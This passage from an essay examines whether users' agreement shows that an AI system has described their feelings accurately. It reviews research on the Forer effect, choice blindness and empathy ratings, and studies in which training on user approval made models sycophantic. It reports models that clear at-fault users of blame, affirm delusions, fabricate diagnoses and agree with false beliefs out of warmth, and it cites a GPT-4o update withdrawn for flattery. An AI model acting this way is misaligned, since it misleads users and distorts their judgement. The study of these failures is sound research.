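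Patients then rated how heard and understood they felt about what mattered in their care. ED GOAL-AI averaged 4.25 out of 5 and their doctors 4.49. Rahman and colleagues call these ratings comparable because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). With only 55 patients, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The study also had no comparison group, and rating a few minutes with a tablet is very different from rating a doctor's care.

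The research staff saw problems that didn't show up in the average. When seriously ill patients became tearful, the system sometimes said "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, because the first phrase claims an experience they haven't had. In one conversation the system made up diagnostic statements, which its instructions prohibited. Yet no patient reported feeling "not at all" heard, which is a fairly clear reason to have a trained observer in the room as well as a questionnaire.

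### Who people think they are talking to

Ratings of empathy also depend on who people think is offering it. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from either an AI system or another person. The researchers labelled some replies truthfully and others falsely to separate the effect of the real source from the effect of the label. The AI system's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

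Labeling replies as AI-written doesn't always cancel their advantage over human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones came from AI and even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. But the raters could judge only whether a reply sounded understanding, not whether it made them feel understood, and the AI label may be easier to overlook on a message meant for somebody else.

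Empathy ratings can change even when the words and their supposed source stay the same. Nyman and colleagues interviewed 75 students about their wellbeing by video call. One group talked to a live interviewer who could paraphrase freely. A second talked to the same interviewer, who was limited to six fixed responses. The third saw recordings of those six responses but believed the call was live. Students in both live groups rated the interviewer as more empathetic than students who saw the recordings did. The second and third groups heard the same responses, chosen by the same rules, so the difference between them must have come largely from cues such as timing and facial expression. These cues can matter a great deal to a person in distress, but they have little to do with whether an account of that person's experience is correct.

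Users' beliefs about who is replying are a minor problem for a developer comparing two chatbots, since users know both are AI, but those beliefs matter much more when someone compares a chatbot with a human benchmark. If Yin and colleagues are right, the smokers who used MIBot might have rated the same replies higher had they thought a counsellor was typing.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people could choose whether to receive empathy from a person or from AI. They tended to choose the person, even though they rated the AI replies more highly. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says that the AI replies also made people feel more heard, cared for and validated. Frequent AI users were no more likely than others to choose AI.

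One possible explanation is that people value the effort behind empathy, because effort shows that they matter to someone. The results only partly fit this, because participants rated the AI system's replies as more effortful than the humans', which is odd if effort is why they preferred humans. Wenger admits that it is unclear whether they believed this or were answering as if the AI system were a person. Cameron suggests that people may accept a less skilful reply from someone who knows them, but this remains a guess because the human empathizers in these studies were strangers.

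A high empathy rating doesn't mean that people would choose what they rated. A developer could keep raising a model's empathy scores while its users still preferred a friend who puts things clumsily. Wenger points out that the studies offered a direct choice between a human and an AI system, which people often don't have. Someone with nobody else to talk to may have to choose between a chatbot's reply and no reply.

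## Does endorsement show that an account is accurate?

A user's endorsement is evidence that an account is accurate only if users are more likely to endorse accurate accounts than inaccurate ones. Psychoanalysts and their critics argued about whether a patient's agreement was such evidence long before chatbots existed, because analysts told patients things about themselves that they could not easily check.

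### Freud on a patient's "yes" and "no"

In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) wrote that he gave little weight to whether a patient agreed with an interpretation. He was replying to a critic who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" by treating agreement as proof that they were right and disagreement as resistance, which also proved them right. Freud thought a patient who says "yes" may have recognized the truth, but may also be agreeing to stop the analyst from looking further. He counted a "yes" only if the patient immediately went on to produce new memories that extended the account. He gave even less weight to a "no", which he thought was rarely a legitimate disagreement and usually meant that the account was incomplete.

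Freud preferred indirect signs. He suggested to a patient that the patient thought a fee too high. The patient tried to reply that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings", a smaller sum, and Freud took the slip as confirmation. The patient was denying the suggestion, so an analyst who treats his reply as confirmation concedes much of the critic's point.

Freud wrote about early childhood events that the patient had forgotten, so the patient had little to check Freud's account against. The user whose sister missed the graduation can check whether she herself feels hurt. Freud's low opinion of a patient's "no" therefore doesn't apply to accounts of present feelings, but his doubts about "yes" still do, because people can agree for convenience about any subject.

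The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought Freud's indirect signs were no more reliable. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1985), he argued that an analyst's expectations can shape everything a patient produces in treatment, including the memories and associations that seem to confirm an account. Freud, who was not impartial about his own work, had dismissed this danger, writing that such an abuse of suggestion "has never occurred in my practice".

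Grünbaum thought Freud's best defence was that only a correct account of a neurosis's unconscious causes can cure it, so a cured patient must have received a correct account. He objected that patients also improve under rival therapies, which give different explanations. Some philosophers reply that Freud never relied on cures alone. Still, Freud's own paper weakens the argument from cures by reporting that when patients could not recall an event, becoming convinced that it had happened helped them just as much as remembering it. If conviction is enough, a patient could presumably benefit from a false account too. Likewise, a user's relief after accepting a chatbot's account is little evidence that the account is correct.

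Karl Popper had made a different complaint, that psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour and so nothing could refute it. Grünbaum disagreed. He thought Freud's theory could be tested and that the evidence for it was poor, as Von Eckardt (1983) explains in *Adolf Grünbaum*. Both complaints apply to chatbots, since a user can agree with an account because it is too vague to be wrong or because they trust its source.

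### Endorsing a description of everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

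The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or 5. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, but only two accepted every statement, so at least 14 gave it the top rating without accepting all of it. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire behind it a 4.

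Forer concluded that people's overall judgments of a description are more misleading than their judgments of its separate statements. This supports asking users about each claim in a chatbot's account, but it would not have solved his main problem. When he asked about the statements separately, 38 of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and they were probably right. Their mistake was to think that the statement showed insight into them in particular. Users can likewise be right to agree with a model's claim about them even if the model has not understood them.

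In the earlier example, 70% of a model's accounts were right, and a "yes" raised the chance that an account was right to about 82%. Suppose the other 30% are vague rather than wrong and show no understanding of the user, and that users accept 87% of them, the share of Forer's students who gave the sketch a 4 or 5. A "yes" then raises the chance that the model has understood the user from 70% to only about 72%.

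Students still fall for fake personality tests. The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test* describes one that Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin ran online with 2,269 students in France between 2017 and 2022. Before learning of the deception, 77% said they would use the test professionally. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people rated made-up predictions from an AI system as more valid and more personalized when the predictions were positive. A flattering account of the graduation would have this advantage over an honest guess, even if both were equally specific.

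### Defending a choice someone else made

Forer's students agreed with statements that were mostly true of them, but in choice blindness experiments, people accept something false about what they have just done. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photos of faces and asked which face they preferred, then secretly handed them the photo they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many people gave confident reasons. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Other counts are a little higher, and *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) puts the share of people who noticed at no more than 26%.

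Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of judgement that developers use to train models. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI-written replies and picked the better one in each pair. On four trials per person, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

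One participant had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they saw one describing Lucifer as a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate". In other explanations, participants drew on the reply they had actually chosen, which suggests they remembered some of it. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the apparent blindness may therefore be reluctance to object, but a developer who records only the answers can't tell who failed to notice and who noticed but didn't object.

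These results probably overstate how easily a chatbot could misdescribe someone's life without the person noticing. Participants had little reason to care which of two strangers' faces or two replies about Lucifer they had picked. Wu cites experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, far more than with faces. People would presumably notice even more if the subject were their own sister. But even at a 50% detection rate, half the errors would go unnoticed. If a chatbot tells a user, "You said you'd decided to cut your sister off", the user may start explaining a decision she never made. A developer can check that claim against the transcript instead of relying on the user's memory.

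Choice blindness also complicates Freud's test. He trusted a "yes" more when the patient added to the account, but Wu's participants explained at length choices they hadn't made. Elaboration is better evidence when it adds information that wasn't in the account. Suppose the user agrees that she doubts the work excuse, then mentions that her sister had booked the day off months earlier. She has evidently compared the account with something she knows. If she only replies that she finds the excuse hard to believe, she may be repeating the account.

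#### Language models accept swaps too

Having language models judge the accounts might not avoid these problems, because some models sometimes accept false claims about their own choices. Wu tested 15 models, most of them now well behind the best available. Each model chose between two replies and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

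Some of the successful models seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds. Among the 13 models in the main comparison, the median model gave way 91% of the time. A user simulator that gives way so easily would be a poor check on an account's accuracy.

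Bad verdicts can also be hard to spot in training data. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a set of human preferences, a reward model trained on them lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the usual test. Reversals did the most damage when the two replies were close in quality. That is a problem for training on accounts of experience, where the choice may be between an honest guess and a slightly more flattering one.

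### Feeling understood and being known

Developers can ask users how well they feel understood overall, instead of asking about a particular account. In the 14-day deployment described in *PAIR*, users' answers were only weakly related to the agent's errors in estimating their emotions. Nineteen adults in the United States talked to the agent about everyday events, in 1,093 sessions altogether. In each session, the agent estimated how pleasant the user's feelings were, how activated or calm the user was, and how much in control they felt. Users rated the same three things on nine-point scales, and also rated how well the agent had understood them.

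If users had felt better understood when the estimates were more accurate, feeling understood would have correlated negatively with the error. The last column of the table gives the 95% interval for that correlation.

| What the agent estimated | Average error, in points | Correlation with the user's own rating | Error and feeling understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 1.20 | 0.68 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
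| Sense of control | 1.30 | 0.54 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Activation | 1.65 | 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

All three intervals include zero, and none allows for more than a weak link in the expected direction. The agent judged reasonably well whether people felt good or bad, but judged poorly how worked up they were. Neither kind of error was closely related to whether people felt understood.

Because the users never saw the estimates, the agent could have described a situation well while putting the wrong number on it. If the agent had told them, "You seem calm, about a 3 out of 9", they might well have corrected it. The deployment is strong evidence against using a general rating of understanding to measure accuracy, but it provides much less evidence about a "yes" to a specific statement.

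In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that can predict which reply a person will prefer are also good at identifying that person's emotions. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with unnamed language models. They then went back over each turn, tagged their emotions, and compared three replies: the model's original, a revision that took their preferences into account, and one they wrote themselves. The researchers then tested how well eleven models could predict the participants' emotion tags and reply preferences from the conversations.

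Success at predicting which reply a user preferred had almost no correlation with success at reading the user's emotions (−0.04 and 0.03 on two measures, across 2,200 pairs of model and conversation). Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting preferences, with 65% of comparisons right, but was average at reading emotions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on one of the emotion measures but did no better than chance at predicting preferences. A developer who chose a model for its skill at predicting what users like would therefore not have been selecting for skill at reading their emotions.

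The correlations probably make the two skills look more separate than they are. All 11 models were bad at naming the exact emotions, and their scores on that measure were too close together for Lubrano and colleagues to tell the models apart reliably. A measure that noisy will correlate weakly with almost anything. One of the three replies was also the participant's own, so a model could have predicted some preferences by recognizing human writing. Participants were also choosing between replies rather than judging descriptions of themselves.

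A small follow-up also raises doubts about how consistent users' verdicts are. Three annotators tried to predict participants' answers in seven conversations, and one annotator had been the participant in one of them. Weeks later, he matched only 60% of his own earlier choices between replies and about 80% of his yes-or-no judgements. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that some of a model's apparent errors arise because users would have answered differently on another day.

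### When people object

Users in the 14-day deployment often disagreed with the agent, even though people can accept astrology and defend choices they never made. Whenever users rated the agent's understanding at 4 or below, it asked for a correction. They corrected its memory, its grasp of the context, the kind of help it offered and its reading of their emotions.

In interviews, one user said the agent took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another pointed out that venting is not the same as being angry. Eight of the 19 said the agent misjudged how strongly they felt. Intensity was among the things it estimated worst, since it worked only from text and couldn't hear tone of voice. So users could identify a real weakness when they discussed particular mistakes, even though their general ratings of understanding did not track the agent's errors.

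Twelve users had some sessions with corrections and some without. On average, their feelings became 0.56 points more pleasant in the sessions without corrections and 0.27 points less pleasant in the sessions with them. Being misunderstood may have made the conversation worse, or people having a bad day may have been harder to help and quicker to object.

Nine users said that their corrections didn't last or that they eventually stopped making them. Others learned to manage the agent, for instance by toning down what they wrote so that it wouldn't overreact. A developer who saw fewer corrections in the second week could easily conclude that the agent's accounts had improved, when some users had just stopped correcting them.

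Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, found stronger objections when an AI system wrote in the user's voice. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each story in the first person, with a more constructive outlook. Participants rated their feelings and the text before and after the rewrite.

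| Measure | Average change | Participants who moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 61% |
| Text fits the person they want to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 54% |
| Text fits the person they are now (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 68% |
| Text feels like their own (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 79% |

Most participants felt better after reading a text that they considered a worse description of themselves. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use endorsement, because it shows that people can like an account's effect on them without accepting that it is true. The wording of the question also matters, because "Was this helpful?" and "Is this you?" would have produced opposite results.

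Several participants resented the model's presumption. One said that it "knows nothing about me beyond the written text". Another asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" A third complained that the rewrite had smoothed over the "jagged parts" of her story, which she wanted to keep. Participants could also edit the text, and one removed a statement that she was committed to embracing her identity, because she didn't feel sure enough to say it. An outside reader would struggle to find errors like these, since a confident, hopeful ending could have been true.

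The study's design made it easy for participants to object. They had just written their own version, which they could compare with the rewrite, and the researchers gave them tools for crossing words out. GPT-4o was also asked to change their outlook, so some loss of authenticity was almost inevitable. Users have much less opportunity to notice what has changed when a chatbot restates their three-sentence message and moves on to advice.

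Even careful readers may accept more than they should. One participant praised the rewrite for describing a past relationship as "beneficial", a word she hadn't thought of using. The word might have described something she already felt, or it might have given her a new opinion of the relationship. Her approval can't show which, just as a patient's conviction couldn't show whether Freud had uncovered a memory or suggested it.

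### Which claims a "yes" can support

Under first-person authority, a speaker's word carries the most weight when it is about their present feelings or intended meanings. According to the experiments, its weight also depends on whether the claim could have been wrong and whether the person checked it.

| Claim about the graduation | What a "yes" supports | What could produce a mistaken "yes" |
|---|---|---|
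| "You're more hurt than angry" | That this is how she feels, fairly strongly | Politeness or a hasty reading |
| "You told me you've decided to cut her off" | Little, since the transcript is better evidence | Forgetting what she said |
| "Family can be complicated for you" | That it is true, but not that the model understood her | The claim fits nearly everyone |
| "You're hurt because she was always the favourite" | That the explanation seems plausible to her | A convincing story about a hidden cause |
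| The whole account | That nothing in it seemed badly wrong | One good sentence carrying the rest |

Claims about causes need particular caution, because people like having their feelings explained. Fourteen of the 19 users in the 14-day deployment described times when the agent had inferred feelings or causes they had not stated, and one valued it for identifying the cause of an emotion she couldn't name. But people are often wrong about the causes of their own choices. Wu cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. If a chatbot had told those shoppers that they chose their pair because it was softer, they would probably have agreed.

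A user's "yes" is strong evidence that a claim is accurate only if most other people in the same situation would reject the claim and the user has an easy way to say that it is wrong. Developers can test the first condition by also showing users accounts written for someone else, as Forer in effect did. If users accept those nearly as often as their own, their endorsement is almost no evidence that the model described their experience accurately.

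## Does training on endorsement make models sycophantic?

Some people who tell a chatbot about a conflict want an accurate account of it, while others mainly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. If a developer uses endorsement as the reward, training combines both groups' judgments into one number. A flattering account can earn a higher reward than an accurate one, even when half the users prefer the accurate one and everyone answers sincerely. This is the strongest reason for keeping endorsement out of the reward altogether.

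### The arithmetic of flattery

Suppose a model can answer the message about the graduation with the faithful account, which is the honest guess at hurt and doubt, or with the flattering account. The endorsement rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| Users | Endorse the faithful account | Endorse the flattering account |
|---|---|---|
| Validation-seekers | 60% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 60% |

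If s is the share of users who seek validation, the average endorsement rates are

faithful = 0.8 − 0.2s

flattering = 0.6 + 0.3s.

When 20% of users seek validation, users endorse the faithful account 76% of the time and the flattering account 66% of the time. The two rates are equal, at 72%, when 40% of users seek validation. When half do, the flattering account leads by 75% to 70%, so a model that can't tell which users seek validation gets the most endorsement by flattering everyone.

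The tipping point depends on how strongly each group responds to flattery. Flattery gains 30 points among validation-seekers and loses 20 among everyone else, so the tipping point is 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%. If flattery lost only 5 points among everyone else, the tipping point would fall to 5 / (5 + 30), or about 14%.

A loss that small is plausible, because people often fail to notice agreement. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer the same Reddit posts as a friend and as a therapist. Both personas were more comforting than the default model. The friend also agreed more with the poster's view of events, while the therapist agreed less and offered more alternative interpretations. Lay raters found the two about equally helpful and desirable.

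A KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from where it started, limits the shift towards flattery but doesn't reverse it. With a penalty of weight λ, the best strategy multiplies the model's original odds of flattering by

e^(gap / λ),

where the gap is the flattering account's lead in average reward. Suppose the model originally flatters 20% of the time and half the users seek validation, so the gap is 0.05. With λ at 0.05, flattery rises to about 40%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to about 97%. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, likewise trace the growth of agreement during training to a gap in average reward.

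### A lower bar or worse judgement?

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this arithmetic. They used the training set-up from RLVER, in which the reward is the simulated user's final mood. Of RLVER's 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe someone who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with that share set to 0%, 12%, the original 24.6% or 50%.

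They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by posters the community had found at fault. Two language models judged whether each reply cleared the poster, meaning that it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. To check these judgments, two people labelled 150 of the replies. Where the two people agreed, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

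Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34% to 36%, while every mix that included them raised it. The increase may have occurred because the model became worse at recognizing who was at fault, or because it recognized fault as well as before but cleared people more readily.

Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

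discrimination = z(share of not-at-fault posters cleared) − z(share of at-fault posters cleared)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of not-at-fault posters cleared) + z(share of at-fault posters cleared)].

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Higher discrimination means the model treats the two groups more differently. A lower criterion means it clears everyone more readily. The percentages in the table's first row are measured, and the rest of the table is calculated from those and the average changes that Zhang and colleagues report under one of their judges.

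| Model | At-fault posters cleared | Not-at-fault posters cleared | Discrimination | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| After training with 50% validation-seekers | about 49% | about 79% | 0.81 | −0.39 |

The model had lowered its threshold for clearing people, so it cleared more who were at fault as well as more who weren't. Its ability to tell the two groups apart did not fall and may have risen slightly, so teaching it to recognize fault would not solve the problem.

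The effect also appeared among users who wanted candour. When at-fault posters added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", the share the model cleared of blame still rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for posters who made no request. During training, the share cleared among simulated users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

The effect also appeared well below the 40% tipping point in the graduation example. The single run with 12% validation-seekers still ended above the original model. One likely reason is that the model rarely challenged anyone during training. Training compares the model's attempts with one another, so a user who would welcome a challenge can reward one only if the model tries it. If every attempt is agreeable, that user's preference has no effect, but a validation-seeker can still reward the most agreeable attempt.

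#### When the model knows what the user wants

A model that can tell users apart doesn't have to flatter all of them. If half the users in the graduation example seek validation, the model could raise average endorsement from 75% to 85% by giving each group the account it prefers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by stating each user's goal during training, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. The resulting models cleared at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault. For at-fault posters with other goals, the share cleared fell by 5 to 33 percentage points, depending on the run and the judge. Making goals visible therefore protected most of the people who wanted candour, but the models almost never told validation-seekers that they were at fault. Whether goals were hidden or visible, the model's verdicts did not follow fault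 more closely than before training.

Few real users say that they want validation, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations might infer it. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A model that learns to single out susceptible users also raises the problem of manipulation.

#### How far the result extends

The main experiments used one small model and one family of user simulators, and separate runs with the same mix of simulated users gave quite different results. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the share the model cleared of blame rose by 13 percentage points in one run with RLVER's original mix and by 6 in another. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar effect with 50% validation-seekers, but the share also rose by 6 points in one of its runs with no validation-seekers. With a third, more lenient judge, the effect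 was much smaller, at about 1 point for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers.

Results from models that other teams had released give some support. Five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues could use cleared more at-fault posters of blame than their base models did when the posters asked for honesty. The largest increase was for Kardia-R1, which cleared 64% under one judge, compared with 30% for its base model. However, the released models differed from their base models in much more than the mix of users, and only one of the two that Zhang and colleagues had singled out in advance clearly showed the effect.

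Developers could easily miss the change. On an established sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original. A test of emotional validation didn't detect the change either, because it counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also points out the user's fault.

### Approval from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update whose training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the update flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality can't capture every preference.

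OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The graduation example shows how that could happen. Suppose the flattering account scores 0.10 lower than the faithful one on the main signal and 0.05 higher on endorsement. The faithful account has the higher total if the two signals have equal weight, but the flattering one does once endorsement has more than twice the weight of the main signal. On this reading, the rollback is evidence against giving users' approval too much weight, and weaker evidence against using it at all. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

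OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's data point to a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one in a thousand conversations having severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

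This doesn't prove that people liked the distortion itself. The risky conversations were more often about relationships and other personal matters, where people may be more inclined to give a chatbot a thumbs-up. Still, a developer who rewarded thumbs-up ratings would reward the risky conversations more than ordinary ones.

Nobody knows what share of real users seek validation. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. By a rough count based on word lists, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% was negative. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued the affirmation, and one compared it to Carl Rogers's "unconditional positive regard". Others wrote instructions telling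 ChatGPT to challenge them. People who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, but their posts show that some users want validation and others don't, as assumed in the arithmetic.

### Warmth, empathy and agreement

A model can also become more agreeable without any reward for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

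Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the training process alone doesn't explain the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which scored lower on knowledge.

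The worry about training on endorsement is that users will endorse warmer accounts, and that a warmer model will then agree with them more. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the second step, on models that are now dated and mostly with questions that have a checkable answer. In Chi and colleagues' study, the therapist persona was more comforting than the default but agreed less, so warmth and agreement don't have to rise together. Whether a warmer model agrees more probably depends a lot on which examples of warmth it learns from.

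People's ratings don't separate the two very well. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The final scale has eight items in three groups. The table gives their correlations with perceived empathy and trust in two samples of nearly 300 people each.

| Part of the scale | Example item | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
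|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 0.34 and 0.34 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 0.09 and −0.06 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.24 and 0.25 |

Readers trusted chatbots less when they noticed fawning, but they rated chatbots that agreed with the user as more empathetic and trusted them no less. If users respond as these readers did, training on perceived empathy would tend to remove gushing compliments and keep the agreement. The model would then seem less sycophantic without being any more accurate. The correlations don't show that agreement caused the higher empathy ratings, and supporting someone's viewpoint is sometimes right. The readers were also outsiders, and a person being flattered may be slower to notice it, which would make the problem worse.

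### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattery from AI models can change how people handle a conflict. They first tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

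Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

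Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving response, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one. Yet people rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated measurably reduced the effect on their judgement. Many described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

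The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. They also measured only intentions after a single conversation, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. The risk is still fairly concrete for the user whose sister missed the graduation. An account that describes the absence as abandonment could make her less likely to answer her sister's next call, and she would probably rate that account highly.

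### Would a narrower question avoid the problem?

A defender of endorsement can object that none of these studies used a person's answer to the question "Did I describe your experience correctly?" as the reward. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a simulated user's mood, OpenAI rewarded approval of whole replies, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate a warm style. Cheng and colleagues did not train any model on users' verdicts.

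This objection is serious because people can like a text and still say that it doesn't describe them, as most participants did when GPT-4o rewrote their stories about stress. A narrower question could also raise the tipping point considerably. Suppose that asking validation-seekers to judge only the description lowers their endorsement of the flattering account from 90% to 70%. Flattery then gains 10 points among them and still loses 20 among everyone else, so the tipping point rises from 40% to about 67%.

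But a narrower question helps only if people answer only what it asks, and speakers tend to give lower ratings to listeners who disagree with them. A user who believes that her sister abandoned her will also consider the word "abandoned" accurate rather than flattering.

A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that rewording the reward may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. They replaced the simulated user's mood with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Models trained with 50% validation-seekers still cleared 13 percentage points more of the at-fault posters who asked for honesty than models trained with none, compared with 17 points more under the mood reward. The conversation included the user's reactions, so the rater probably rewarded whatever had pleased the user. RAPO's judge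 also reads simulated reactions and could have the same weakness.

These results therefore don't directly measure the effects of training on endorsement, but that doesn't show that asking a narrower question would be safe. The most likely result is less sycophancy than with thumbs-up ratings, but still some, especially where a flattering word can pass as a description. Developers could test this by repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with simulated users who judge only whether an account matches their profile, including some who are biased towards flattering versions.

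### Describing a fear without confirming it

Delusional beliefs are the hardest case for this distinction. Suppose a user writes: "My neighbours have put microphones in my walls. I haven't slept for three nights." A model could give any of these accounts:

| Account | What it does with the fear | What it does with the microphones |
|---|---|---|
| "You're frightened and exhausted, and you believe your neighbours are listening to you." | Describes it | Describes the user's belief |
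| "You're frightened and exhausted because you've realized that your neighbours are listening to you." | Describes it | Confirms them |
| "There are no microphones. You're just tired." | Dismisses it | Denies them |

The first account can be entirely accurate even if there are no microphones, because the user's fear and belief are real. The second differs by only a few words and contains no praise, but the word "realize" implies that the microphones exist. A test for compliments or explicit agreement could easily miss this.

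Whether endorsement favours the first account depends on how certain the user is. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, cited here as *Position* (2026), discusses reports of conversations in which people expressed fear or uncertainty about what was happening to them. The chatbots kept affirming the frightening interpretation and didn't suggest ordinary explanations. When the user is unsure, a confirming account is also a poor description because it leaves out the doubt. A user asked specifically about that doubt might well reject the account.

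A user who is convinced that there are microphones in their walls may object to a description that says "you believe" this, and answer that they know it. They would sincerely consider an account that treats the microphones as real to be more accurate, so even asking them only whether the description is accurate would reward the model for confirming the belief. The user has first-person authority over their fear and over whether they hold the belief, but not over what is in the walls. A developer could ask the user only about the feeling, but would then need some other way to judge what the model says about the microphones.

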